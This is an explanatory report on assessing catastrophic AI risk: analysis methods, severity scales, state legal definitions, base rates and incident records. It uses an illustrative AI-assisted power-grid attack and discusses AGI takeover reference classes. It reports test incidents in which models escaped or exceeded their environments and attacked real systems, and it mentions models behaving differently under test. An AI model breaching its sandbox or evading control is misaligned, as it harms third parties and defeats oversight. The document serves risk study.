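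A utility might examine the function "let engineers operate substations from home". One failure mode is that the system accepts a stolen password. With illustrative scores of 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, the risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 7 = 252. If a second login step cuts the likelihood score to 1, the number falls to 63. A high score on the detection scale normally means that the failure is hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues print the scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, which would give an obvious failure a higher priority than a hidden one.

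System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller sends commands to some process and receives feedback from it. They then ask whether it would be unsafe for the controller to fail to give each command, give it wrongly or give it at the wrong time. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could happen.

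In the grid scenario, the controller might be the developer's monitoring team, the command might be "suspend this account", and the feedback might be the log of the agent's actions. The command is unsafe if the team never issues it, if it locks out a utility's own security staff, or if it arrives after the agent has handed over working attack code. One possible cause is that the agent runs partly on the group's own computers, where the log doesn't record its actions. In that case every component has worked as designed, so FMEA, which looks for parts that fail, can easily miss the problem.

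Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and about five explaining STPA, using a new surgical technique. Each explanation was followed by a ten-minute discussion. The participants strongly agreed that such methods would add structure their work lacked. They liked FMEA's orderly steps, and they valued STPA for starting with the people affected and for showing an AI system in the context of other systems.

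Participants also foresaw problems. One researcher said that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries, which leaves FMEA without distinct parts to examine. Others asked how either FMEA or STPA would work for a general-purpose model with no defined use. Product teams are rewarded for launching products, so they have little incentive to support a slow analysis, and one product manager thought companies might have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants expected STPA to need more training than FMEA, because many of them already knew a method similar to FMEA.

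These are first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering. Nobody in the study analysed a real system with either method, so it shows that the methods appealed to practitioners, but not that they find more hazards. The participants were also thinking of harms such as discrimination, and one example of a failure mode was a chatbot that responds less favourably to people from poorer postcodes. The worry about general-purpose models applies more strongly to catastrophic risks, because the worst scenarios usually involve those models.

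*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) applies two methods to a hypothetical uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. Both methods start from a model of the whole system, including the people in it. In the "broken nodes" method, analysts map the system's purposes and functions and ask what follows if one of them fails. In the "broken links" method, they map how people, machines and tasks depend on information from one another and ask what follows if a message does not get through. Both methods need only a description of the intended system, so analysts can use them before anyone has built it.

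Salmon and colleagues identified five kinds of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. They thought the defence industry could manage most of the performance risks with its existing design processes. But they found that goal alignment and super-intelligence, which concern an AI that pursues the wrong goals or surpasses human abilities, were new to conventional safety management. HFACS, for example, has categories for pilot fatigue and managerial negligence but none for an aircraft that pursues its own goals.

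An analysis of an imagined aircraft can show that such risks are conceivable and where they would enter the system, but not how likely they are. Salmon and colleagues conclude that engineers still have to develop controls for every kind of risk except sub-optimal performance. They consider rules for the developers, controls inside the AGI, and safeguards in the organisations and wider society around it.

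## Setting classes of severity

The highest severity class in the FAA's general scheme starts at three deaths, so it would include both a crash that kills three people and the extinction of humanity. This works in aviation because a single airliner carries a few hundred people. AI scenarios range from one victim to all eight billion people alive, so a scheme for them needs more classes at the top.

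### Extending the scale

The simplest extension multiplies each boundary by ten. The classes are then 1 to 9 deaths, 10 to 99, 100 to 999 and so on, up to a tenth class that ranges from one billion deaths to the death of everyone alive. Tenfold steps are suitable because nobody can forecast the death toll of an unprecedented disaster much more precisely than that. They also match the tenfold likelihood bands. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 500 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths both equal half an expected death, so moving up one severity class offsets moving down one likelihood band.

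Before using such a scale, an assessor has to settle the unit of harm, the area, the period and whether recovery is possible. Suppose the two-week blackout in the power-grid scenario kills 500 people and causes $10 billion in damage.

Severity classes need a defined unit, area and period. The unit could be deaths, serious injuries or money, and even "deaths" needs a definition. After a winter power cut, a coroner may count only patients whose medical equipment stopped, while a statistician who compares total deaths with the seasonal norm will also count people who died of cold at home. The area matters when classes use proportions of the population. Five hundred deaths are 1 in 10,000 people in a region of five million, but 1 in 16 million worldwide. The period determines whether deaths in the following months count, and whether ten smaller attacks in a year count as one event or ten. The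 assessor chooses this period separately from the one used to estimate likelihood.

Recovery is hardest to put into numbers. A utility can rebuild a power grid, but a society may never fully recover from some events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a helpful table by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that separates how far a harm reaches from how badly it affects each person. Scope ranges from one person to a locality, the whole world and all future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to crushing. The blackout is local in scope, endurable for most people in the region and crushing for those who die.

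### Six levels in the PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues use six harm severity levels, each with boundaries for several kinds of harm. The table gives the lower boundaries for deaths and damage, with one of their examples for each level.

| Level | Deaths | Damage in dollars | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | 200 million | A plane crash |
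| 3, severe | 700 | 7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | 40 billion (probably meant to be 400 billion) | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | 35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | 400 trillion | A third world war |

The steps between levels grow from a factor of 20 at the bottom to more than 140 at the top. Wisakanto and colleagues set the boundaries by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each is the sum of the two before it), which gives 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. They then rounded the results. They wanted growing steps because the effects of AI can cascade from a local incident through whole societies. As a result, the most severe classes are very wide. Level 5 covers 3.5 million to just under 500 million deaths, and level 6 includes both a war that kills one person in sixteen and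 extinction.

The scale starts with boundaries for deaths and matches them to equally bad amounts of other harms. At the first three levels, one death is equivalent to about 10 million dollars, or to 300 people out of work for a year or more. At that rate the fourth boundary should be 400 billion dollars, so the printed figure of 40 billion looks like a misprint. The jobs column has a clearer error, with 12 million unemployed at level 4 and only 15,000 at level 5. The rate also stops making sense at level 6, where 500 million deaths would correspond to 5 quadrillion dollars, more than all the wealth in the world. An organisation that adopts the scale should correct these figures before it rates any risks.

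The blackout is level 2 by deaths and level 3 by damage. Under the framework, assessors should record the highest level they estimate, which makes the attack "severe". Adding the harms together also gives level 3, because 500 deaths valued at 10 million dollars each come to 5 billion dollars, and the 10 billion in damage brings the total to 15 billion.

### The legal definitions

California and New York have each put a definition of catastrophic risk into law. California enacted its Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A risk is catastrophic if a developer could foresee that such a model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to one of two outcomes:

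- death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or
- more than one billion dollars of damage to property or loss of it.

An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the first cut-off at 100 people. Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people meets the current cut-off even if no one dies.

Besides a high toll, the definition requires that the model did at least one of three things. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

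The current version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same cut-offs and the same test of conduct. The law firm Morrison Foerster also finds the two definitions identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act excludes falls in the value of shares, so share losses in a stock-market panic after a blackout would not count towards the billion dollars.

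The grid attack's 500 deaths are ten times the first cut-off. But if the criminals direct the agent throughout, the attack has human supervision and probably falls outside the definition, however many people die. If the agent chooses to disable the equipment, the attack may fall within the definition. The wording does not specify how much a criminal has to intervene for the supervision to be "meaningful".

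The definition triggers duties for developers, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York). A low cut-off suits a duty to report, because regulators want to hear of a billion-dollar accident long before one that kills millions. But a single cut-off can't help anyone rank the risks above it. The definition also covers only single incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up through thousands of small ones.

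### The definitions in research

Researchers generally set the threshold for catastrophic risk much higher than the law does. Chin uses Koessler and Schuett's definition, which requires several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risks as the subset that threaten humanity's long-term potential. The definition's threshold for deaths is tens of thousands of times the legal one.

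Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10 per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people, over a wide area but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover. The word "affects" is the weak point of this definition. One of their historical examples, the influenza pandemic of 1918, killed 50 to 100 million people, at most about one in twenty of those then alive. It meets the 10 per cent test only if people who fell ill and recovered also count. Another example, a cyberattack that cripples one nation's infrastructure, would meet the test only in India or China, unless the damage spread abroad.

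Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a five-point scale. The top class starts at one million deaths, 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. They contrast this with a forecasting tournament by Karger and colleagues, in which a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths. At the lower end, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote Clymer and colleagues' definition: "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".

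The same illustrative blackout, with 500 deaths and 10 billion dollars of damage, comes out as follows.

| Scale | Class of the blackout | Is it catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's general scheme | Top class by deaths | Yes by deaths, but the scheme excludes deliberate attacks |
| California and New York | Above the cut-off for deaths | Only if the agent acted without meaningful human supervision |
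| Clymer and colleagues | Too few deaths, enough damage | Yes, because of the damage |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Level 2 by deaths, level 3 by damage | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | "Severe", the fourth of five classes | No |
| Chin | Far below several million deaths | No |
| Grey and Segerie | Local risk | No |

None of these answers is wrong, so when experts give "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe", the number means little unless they also state how severe an event must be to count. Without that cut-off, a reader may picture anything from this blackout to the death of a tenth of humanity.

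Feakins and colleagues also question cut-offs of this kind. They ask whether a model that pursues a badly specified goal, a known hazard, becomes a concern only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. The first question is less of a problem if the assessor rates each outcome separately, as the FAA advises, because the hazard can then stay on the list with outcomes ranging from a corrupted spreadsheet to a disaster. Someone still has to set the cut-off, and in California and New York the legislature has done so.

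### Harms without a body count

Suppose a government uses AI surveillance to end free elections in a country of 300 million people, without killing anyone or destroying any property. This is not a catastrophic risk under the two state laws, which count only deaths, serious injuries and property damage. It might be one under Chin's definition, if the change severely disrupted the world's political order. Grey and Segerie list authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people among their catastrophic examples, and they would call the risk existential if nobody could ever remove the regime, even if everyone survived.

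Scales with several classes cover such cases with verbal descriptions, called anchors. Wisakanto and colleagues place "unprecedented levels of social control and oppression" in level 5, alongside 3.5 million deaths. In the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in (a permanent dictatorship) is in the top class. An assessor finds the description closest to the case and checks whether the other harms in that class seem about equally bad. For effects such as a loss of trust, Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest rough calculations and structured expert judgement.

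The anchors depend on value judgements that reasonable people dispute. Wisakanto and colleagues place Brexit at level 4, alongside the Iraq War. Somebody who thinks that a peaceful change in trade relations cannot be as severe as a war with a six-figure death toll would draw the whole scale differently. Political harms should still be included, because omitting them amounts to giving them a severity of zero. But because the judgements are disputed, the people who set the anchors should publish their reasons, and the group should include people who are not engineers.

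The problem grows as one scale covers more kinds of harm. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues had to fit ten areas of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and damage to institutions, into five classes. The top class equates one million deaths with 100 billion dollars, which values a death at 100,000 dollars. Wisakanto and colleagues use a rate 100 times higher, at which 100 billion dollars would correspond to only 10,000 deaths. At that rate, a financial loss enters the top class at a much lower level of harm than deaths do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

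Two experts who both choose "catastrophic" may therefore have different events in mind, such as a market crash and a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The classes are also wide. "Severe" covers about 100 to a million deaths, so it includes both the blackout and a disaster a thousand times as deadly. The blackout's damage is exactly at the upper limit of the class, which is 10 billion dollars in the paper's summary of the scale. That summary has no class for a loss of 50 billion dollars, because the next class starts at 100 billion.

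Harm to AI systems had no column of its own, so the experts were supposed to adapt the one for human and civil rights. They found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left these answers out of their main charts.

A single class also doesn't show whether an event is severe in one way or in all ten. Wisakanto and colleagues partly address this by also sorting scenarios under six kinds of breakdown, including breakdowns of critical infrastructure, governance and public health. An organisation can go further by giving each kind of harm its own class and using the highest to decide what action to take. The blackout's record would then show level 2 for deaths and level 3 for damage, and a hospital planner and an insurer could each use the part they need.

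### If extinction has no upper limit

Extinction creates a different problem, because some people think its severity has no limit. Feakins and colleagues describe the difficulty for an ordinary risk assessment. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity would appear to be infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero gives infinity again, with awkward results:

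- A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction outranks a certain disaster that kills a million people.
- A one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-a-trillion chance rank equally.
- A safeguard that makes extinction a thousand times less likely does not improve the rating.

Eight billion deaths are a finite number, so the argument's supporters also count the generations that would never be born. Grey and Segerie add that humanity could not learn from such a mistake and do better next time. Even a finite total could outweigh every other risk. If extinction prevented 10¹⁶ future lives (an illustrative figure), a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would count as 10,000 expected deaths, the same as twenty power-grid attacks that were certain to happen. The ranking of risks would then depend on guesses about the smallest probabilities in the assessment.

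The argument relies on multiplying likelihood by damage, a shortcut that Kaplan and Garrick rejected. An assessor who records the two separately can class extinction as the worst outcome and still see that some risks are far less likely than others to cause it. Someone then has to decide how to respond to these risks, and there are several proposals for doing so.

Feakins and colleagues point to a principle from British safety regulation, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Those responsible for a risk keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works well for a chemical plant, but it does not answer the argument on its own, because it gives a stopping point only when severity is finite. If extinction is infinitely bad, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no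 cost is disproportionate.

Capping the severity scale keeps the rated risk of extinction finite, so a safeguard that cuts the probability of extinction a thousandfold can earn a better rating. Wisakanto and colleagues write that advanced AI could lead to "unbounded harms", but their severity scale stops at level 6, and each combination of severity and likelihood gets a risk level from 0 to 9. Aviation rules similarly allow a catastrophic failure condition at a probability of one in a billion per flight hour instead of requiring zero. However, level 6 treats extinction as no worse than 500 million deaths. A separate class above it for harm without recovery would distinguish the two without making severity infinite.

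Some people believe that no number of ordinary disasters could be as bad as the loss of the whole future. An absolute rule fits their view better than a trade-off between the two. Aviation's single-failure rule is absolute in this way, and an AI developer could likewise refuse to release any model for which the failure of one safeguard could lead to extinction. People must be able to check whether such a rule has been met. This excludes a requirement of zero probability, because nobody can prove that a probability is zero. Such a requirement might also forbid every option, including leaving an existing system as it is.

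An organisation can use both a cap and an absolute rule. The cap lets it rank its risks and see whether its safeguards help, while the rule stops it from accepting a risk of extinction just because the expected benefits look large enough.

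## Estimating likelihood from past cases

After placing an outcome in a severity class, an assessor estimates how often to expect it. The most direct way is to count how often it has happened before. If 2 out of 400 similar dams failed over 50 years, the base rate is 2 failures in 400 × 50 = 20,000 dam-years, or one in 10,000 dam-years. An engineer would then adjust that rate for the condition of a particular dam.

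Estimating likelihood from past cases requires a count of failures, a measure of exposure, and a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the one in question. For catastrophes from advanced AI, the count is zero, the exposure is unclear, and people disagree about which cases are similar.

### What a record without failures shows

A record without failures can make high failure rates implausible, but it cannot prove that failure is impossible. Suppose a machine fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and that no use affects the next. The chance of getting through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A machine that fails half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting through four uses without a failure, so a record of four such uses is evidence against that rate.

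Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p for which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Engineers and doctors call this shortcut the rule of three, and it works badly for short records.

| Uses without failure (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
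|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A hundred uses without a failure are compatible with a rate of 2 per cent and also with one in a trillion. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound is not necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure and that conditions stay the same, so a hundred safe landings in calm weather are weak evidence about landings in a storm.

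### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

The FAA permits a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing from experience alone that an aircraft meets this limit takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is 340,000 years of nonstop flight for one aircraft, or 167 years for all United States airlines together at 18 million hours a year.

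Engineers can estimate how often a hardware system will fail by measuring the failure rates of its parts, which are much higher than the system's, and combining them. But software has no parts that wear out. It fails when an unusual input triggers a mistake in the design, and every copy contains the same mistake.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the curve, but they showed that this still takes far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the output. If three versions failed independently, one could multiply their failure rates and quickly reach a very low combined rate. But experiments had found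 that separate teams' programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and proving independence at such low rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing. A requirement that several teams misunderstand is a common cause of failure, as contaminated fluid was for the two valves.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examines how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. Someone who starts with no strong opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The same rule applies to records of other lengths. Other evidence, such as good development practice, mathematical proof and the record of similar programs, can add to confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could close a gap of several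 orders of magnitude between the reliability demonstrated and the reliability required. They advised against designs whose safety depends on a reliability that nobody can demonstrate.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Three million test tasks without a dangerous action would put the upper bound on the rate of such actions at one in a million per task, and a large developer could run that many. At that rate, a product that handles a billion tasks a day (an illustrative figure) could still take 1,000 dangerous actions a day. The bound would hold only if the test tasks resembled what real users and attackers ask for, and if the model behaved in tests as it does elsewhere.

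### Four years without an AI catastrophe

Here, a catastrophe is a single event that kills at least a million people and in which an AI system plays a substantial part. No such event occurred in the four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If each year is treated as one trial, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the annual probability of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53 per cent. Using 48 monthly trials instead gives a bound of 6 per cent a month, which compounds to the same 53 per cent over a year.

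To get a single estimate instead of a bound, an assessor has to add a prior, a statement of how likely each possible value of p seemed before the record began. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With his prior, the chance of failure in the next trial after n trials with s failures is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For four years without a failure, that is 1/6, or 17 per cent. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. It leads to (s + 0.5)/(n + 1), or 10 per cent for the same record. Neither estimate uses any information specific to AI, so any other hazard with the same record would get the same results.

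The next table shows how little the four years contribute. The last two priors are illustrative, and each treats earlier knowledge as if it were a record of one failure in either 100 or 10,000 years.

| Prior | Yearly probability at the start | After four clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 17% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 10% |
| One failure in 100 years | 1% | 0.96% |
| One failure in 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.01% |

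The fall from 50 to 17 per cent depends on a starting estimate of one catastrophe every other year, which hardly anyone held in 2022. Someone who had reasons to start at 1 per cent should still be very close to 1 per cent. If the true risk were 10 per cent a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 66 per cent, and if it were 1 per cent a year, the chance would be 96 per cent. Someone who thought these two risks equally likely in 2022 should now favour the lower one by about three to two. The four years are evidence against a risk of 50 per cent a year, but they do little to distinguish between risks below 10 per cent.

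Even the bound of 53 per cent is too low if the danger grows with use. Suppose that each unit of use carries the same risk and that the use of AI doubles every year, so that each year contains more use than all earlier years combined. The four years then contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and the fifth will contain 16. The upper bound for the fifth year is 1 − 0.05^(16/15), or 96 per cent.

### Choosing a reference class

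When a record is this short, the obvious remedy is to borrow a longer one from similar cases. The power-grid attack shows how much depends on which cases the analyst borrows. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that records for the whole world over 12 years contain:

- 600 break-ins by criminals at electricity companies;
- three cyberattacks that cut off power, all by states and all over within a day;
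- no criminal attack that cut off power for two weeks.

Three cyberattacks caused outages, a rate of one every four years, but none was criminal or lasted long enough, so the class that fits the scenario exactly has no cases. For that class, the upper bound on the annual likelihood is 22 per cent and the Jeffreys estimate is about 4 per cent, most of which again comes from the prior.

Counting the 600 break-ins leaves the upper bound on the yearly risk unchanged. None led to a two-week outage, so the bound is 0.5 per cent per break-in, but at 50 break-ins a year this is again 22 per cent a year. All these figures are for the whole world. If it has 200 regional grids of equal risk, a worldwide risk of 4 per cent is 0.02 per cent for each grid. For most of the 12 years, the attackers had no capable AI agent, so the base rate describes the risk before the change that the assessment is about.

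For a catastrophe in which AI itself takes control, the analyst has to use past cases that are much less similar. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* may have been the first systematic attempt to do this. It follows research by Daniel Kahneman, Philip Tetlock and others, in which good forecasters start from a base rate, even when it feels wrong, and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes that would include the arrival of superhuman AGI, and used each to estimate the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. The ranges below are for a 50-year period.

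| Reference class | What it counts | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Animals that died out, and land or biomass taken over, after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 0 to 67% | Almost 0 to 50% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, bioterrorism and others | 0 to 0.056% | |
| Governments and companies | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | | 4.7 to 50% |
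| Earlier inventions | Inventions that seemed threatening, or that transformed society | 0.6 to 6.3% | 1.3 to 18% |
| Current AI systems | Serious incidents so far; work that AI could automate | 0 to 0.1% | 34 to 69% |
| Defective products | Recalled cars and meat, withdrawn drugs | Almost 0 to 59% | |

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the class of newly capable species and concluded that reasonable ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and AI control of human resources between 5 and 60 per cent. Most of the figures behind the second range are shares of resources, so the range is not the chance of a takeover. For example, a government that spends a third of national income does not have a one-in-three chance of controlling everything. Freitas-Groff also notes that AI control of resources could in theory leave people better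 off.

Several of the averages need correcting before anyone uses them. An average must lie within the range of its data, but the weighted mean for the AI share of the economy is 30.5 per cent, below the lowest estimate of 34.3 per cent, and one of the means for deaths from current AI systems is above the highest estimate.

The class of newly capable species has the most intuitive appeal. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths) died out in the millennia after humans reached them, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. But these hundreds of extinctions share one cause, humans, so they are closer to one example of a dangerous new species than to hundreds. Freitas-Groff tried to allow for this by also counting other clever animals whose arrival did not cause such damage. Dividing the 50 per cent by the eight species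 of great ape gives about 6 per cent, while dividing it by some 450 species of primate gives about 0.1 per cent, and there is no biological reason to prefer either denominator.

The most natural reference class for AI is earlier inventions. No invention has ended humanity, so the estimate depends on the Jeffreys prior and the number of inventions counted. If seven threatening inventions have caused no extinction, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6 per cent. With 81 inventions, it is 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.6 per cent. These figures are almost exactly the ends of Freitas-Groff's range, where the high end came from counting broad categories of invention and the low end from counting single inventions. An analyst who lists "weapons of mass destruction" as one item will therefore estimate a higher risk from AI than one who lists each weapon separately.

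Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, have the best data but resemble advanced AI the least. The worry about advanced AI is that it might look for a way around the defences, which an asteroid doesn't do. Risk estimates based on defective products range from a regulator's standard for acceptable cancer risk to the share of cars subject to recall, which is wide enough to be consistent with almost any prior opinion.

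### Is the base rate zero, or is there none?

An event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. Before August 1945, for example, no city had been destroyed by a nuclear weapon. Some sceptics overlook this when they argue that this search is unnecessary because humanity has never gone extinct, so any estimate should start from a base rate of zero. Starting at exactly zero would also mean that no test result or accident could ever change the estimate, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero.

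A better version of the argument uses the rule of three. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, which puts an upper bound of roughly 1 in 100,000 a year on extinction from causes that were present throughout, such as asteroids and volcanoes. This bound is useful for natural hazards but doesn't cover capable AI, which has existed for only the last few of those years. Any record of survival is also limited because only survivors can consult it, so people in a world that had been very lucky would find the same clean record as people in a safe one.

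The opposite objection is that no suitable class exists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that choosing a class always takes some intuition, and that some events are more unusual than others. A car insurer's risk estimates might differ by 20 per cent depending on the data set, which is good enough for setting premiums. Greece's possible exit from the euro had no exact precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI is much more unusual, and that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

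Asteroid impacts are an exception among extinction risks because past cases can be used to estimate their likelihood. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size increases, and can estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. From this they can work out how often an impact of that size occurs, even though nobody has ever seen one. Freitas-Groff tried a similar method for AI, fitting curves to the number of deaths in past incidents to estimate the chance of one that kills eight billion people, and described the result as tenuous and a poor fit. The asteroid method works because large and small asteroids obey the same physics, but there is no similar reason to expect an AI takeover to follow the same pattern as smaller incidents such as self-driving car crashes.

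Freitas-Groff replies to such objections that base rates should start a discussion, not end it. Critics complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff argues that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or a low number. For example, a reader who learns that a colleague's estimate of 10 per cent is based on the extinction of the mammoth can ask whether the analogy holds.

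Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case about the numbers. The range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 spans a factor of about 1,700, which is wider than three tenfold likelihood bands, and its ends depend on choices such as how to count apes. An official could not use this evidence to place the risk in a band, let alone to defend a costly restriction. But the lack of a reference class is not evidence that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also object only to using forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their objection applies more strongly to gradual or sudden loss of control, which has no comparable past cases, than to the grid scenario. Criminals have attacked utilities for years, which gives the grid scenario a limited but usable reference class for everything except AI's contribution.

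### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

Industries with few disasters learn mostly from less serious incidents. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system receives on the order of 100,000 reports a year.

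NASA warns against using these reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. If reports about a runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or a newsletter may have just mentioned it. Airlines measure rates with onboard recorders, which log every flight. The recorders show what fraction of flights descend too fast towards a certain airport, and the written reports help explain why.

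Nuclear regulators go further and estimate how likely each close call was to become an accident. In the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, analysts at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a model of the power plant to study events such as a failed pump or a loss of outside electricity. They calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, but the commission's analysts estimated the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

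An analyst could treat the grid attack in the same way. Suppose that in six of the 600 illustrative break-ins the criminals reached the control systems before being stopped, and that each time they had a 1-in-20 chance of causing a two-week outage. Together the six events count as 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 of an attack, which over 12 years gives 2.5 per cent a year. Unlike the Jeffreys estimate of 4 per cent, this figure reflects how close the attackers came, but its accuracy depends on the 1-in-20 estimate. For a reactor, that number comes from a detailed plant model, and such models have a mixed record when compared with real accidents. For the grid, it would be a specialist's judgement.

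Close calls help estimate the likelihood of an accident only if they could have led to that kind of accident. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City, where managers had been reassured by a low rate of ordinary injuries. Slips and cuts have different causes from an overfilled tower of fuel, so having fewer of them did not make an explosion less likely. A drop in chatbots' wrong answers would be equally weak evidence that sabotage or loss of control had become less likely.

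### What AI incident records contain

AI has counterparts to the aviation reports, notably the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that reporting to these collections is voluntary and that they are not coordinated with each other. Information about exposure is even scarcer. Some developers have published summary statistics on how people use their models, but most of what is known about where companies deploy them comes from surveys, voluntary reports and public registers. Without such figures, a doubling of recorded incidents in a year could be due to greater danger, more use or more press coverage.

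Even counting the monitor's entries requires care, because one entry can cover several incidents. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with a software-written summary, treats break-ins at three organisations as a single event. The AI company Anthropic had been testing how well its Claude models could hack. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet, and they attacked real systems.

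Those cases show how much a count depends on the effort put into searching. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached another company. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the company found three incidents. The review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found this set in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and that it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to read, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

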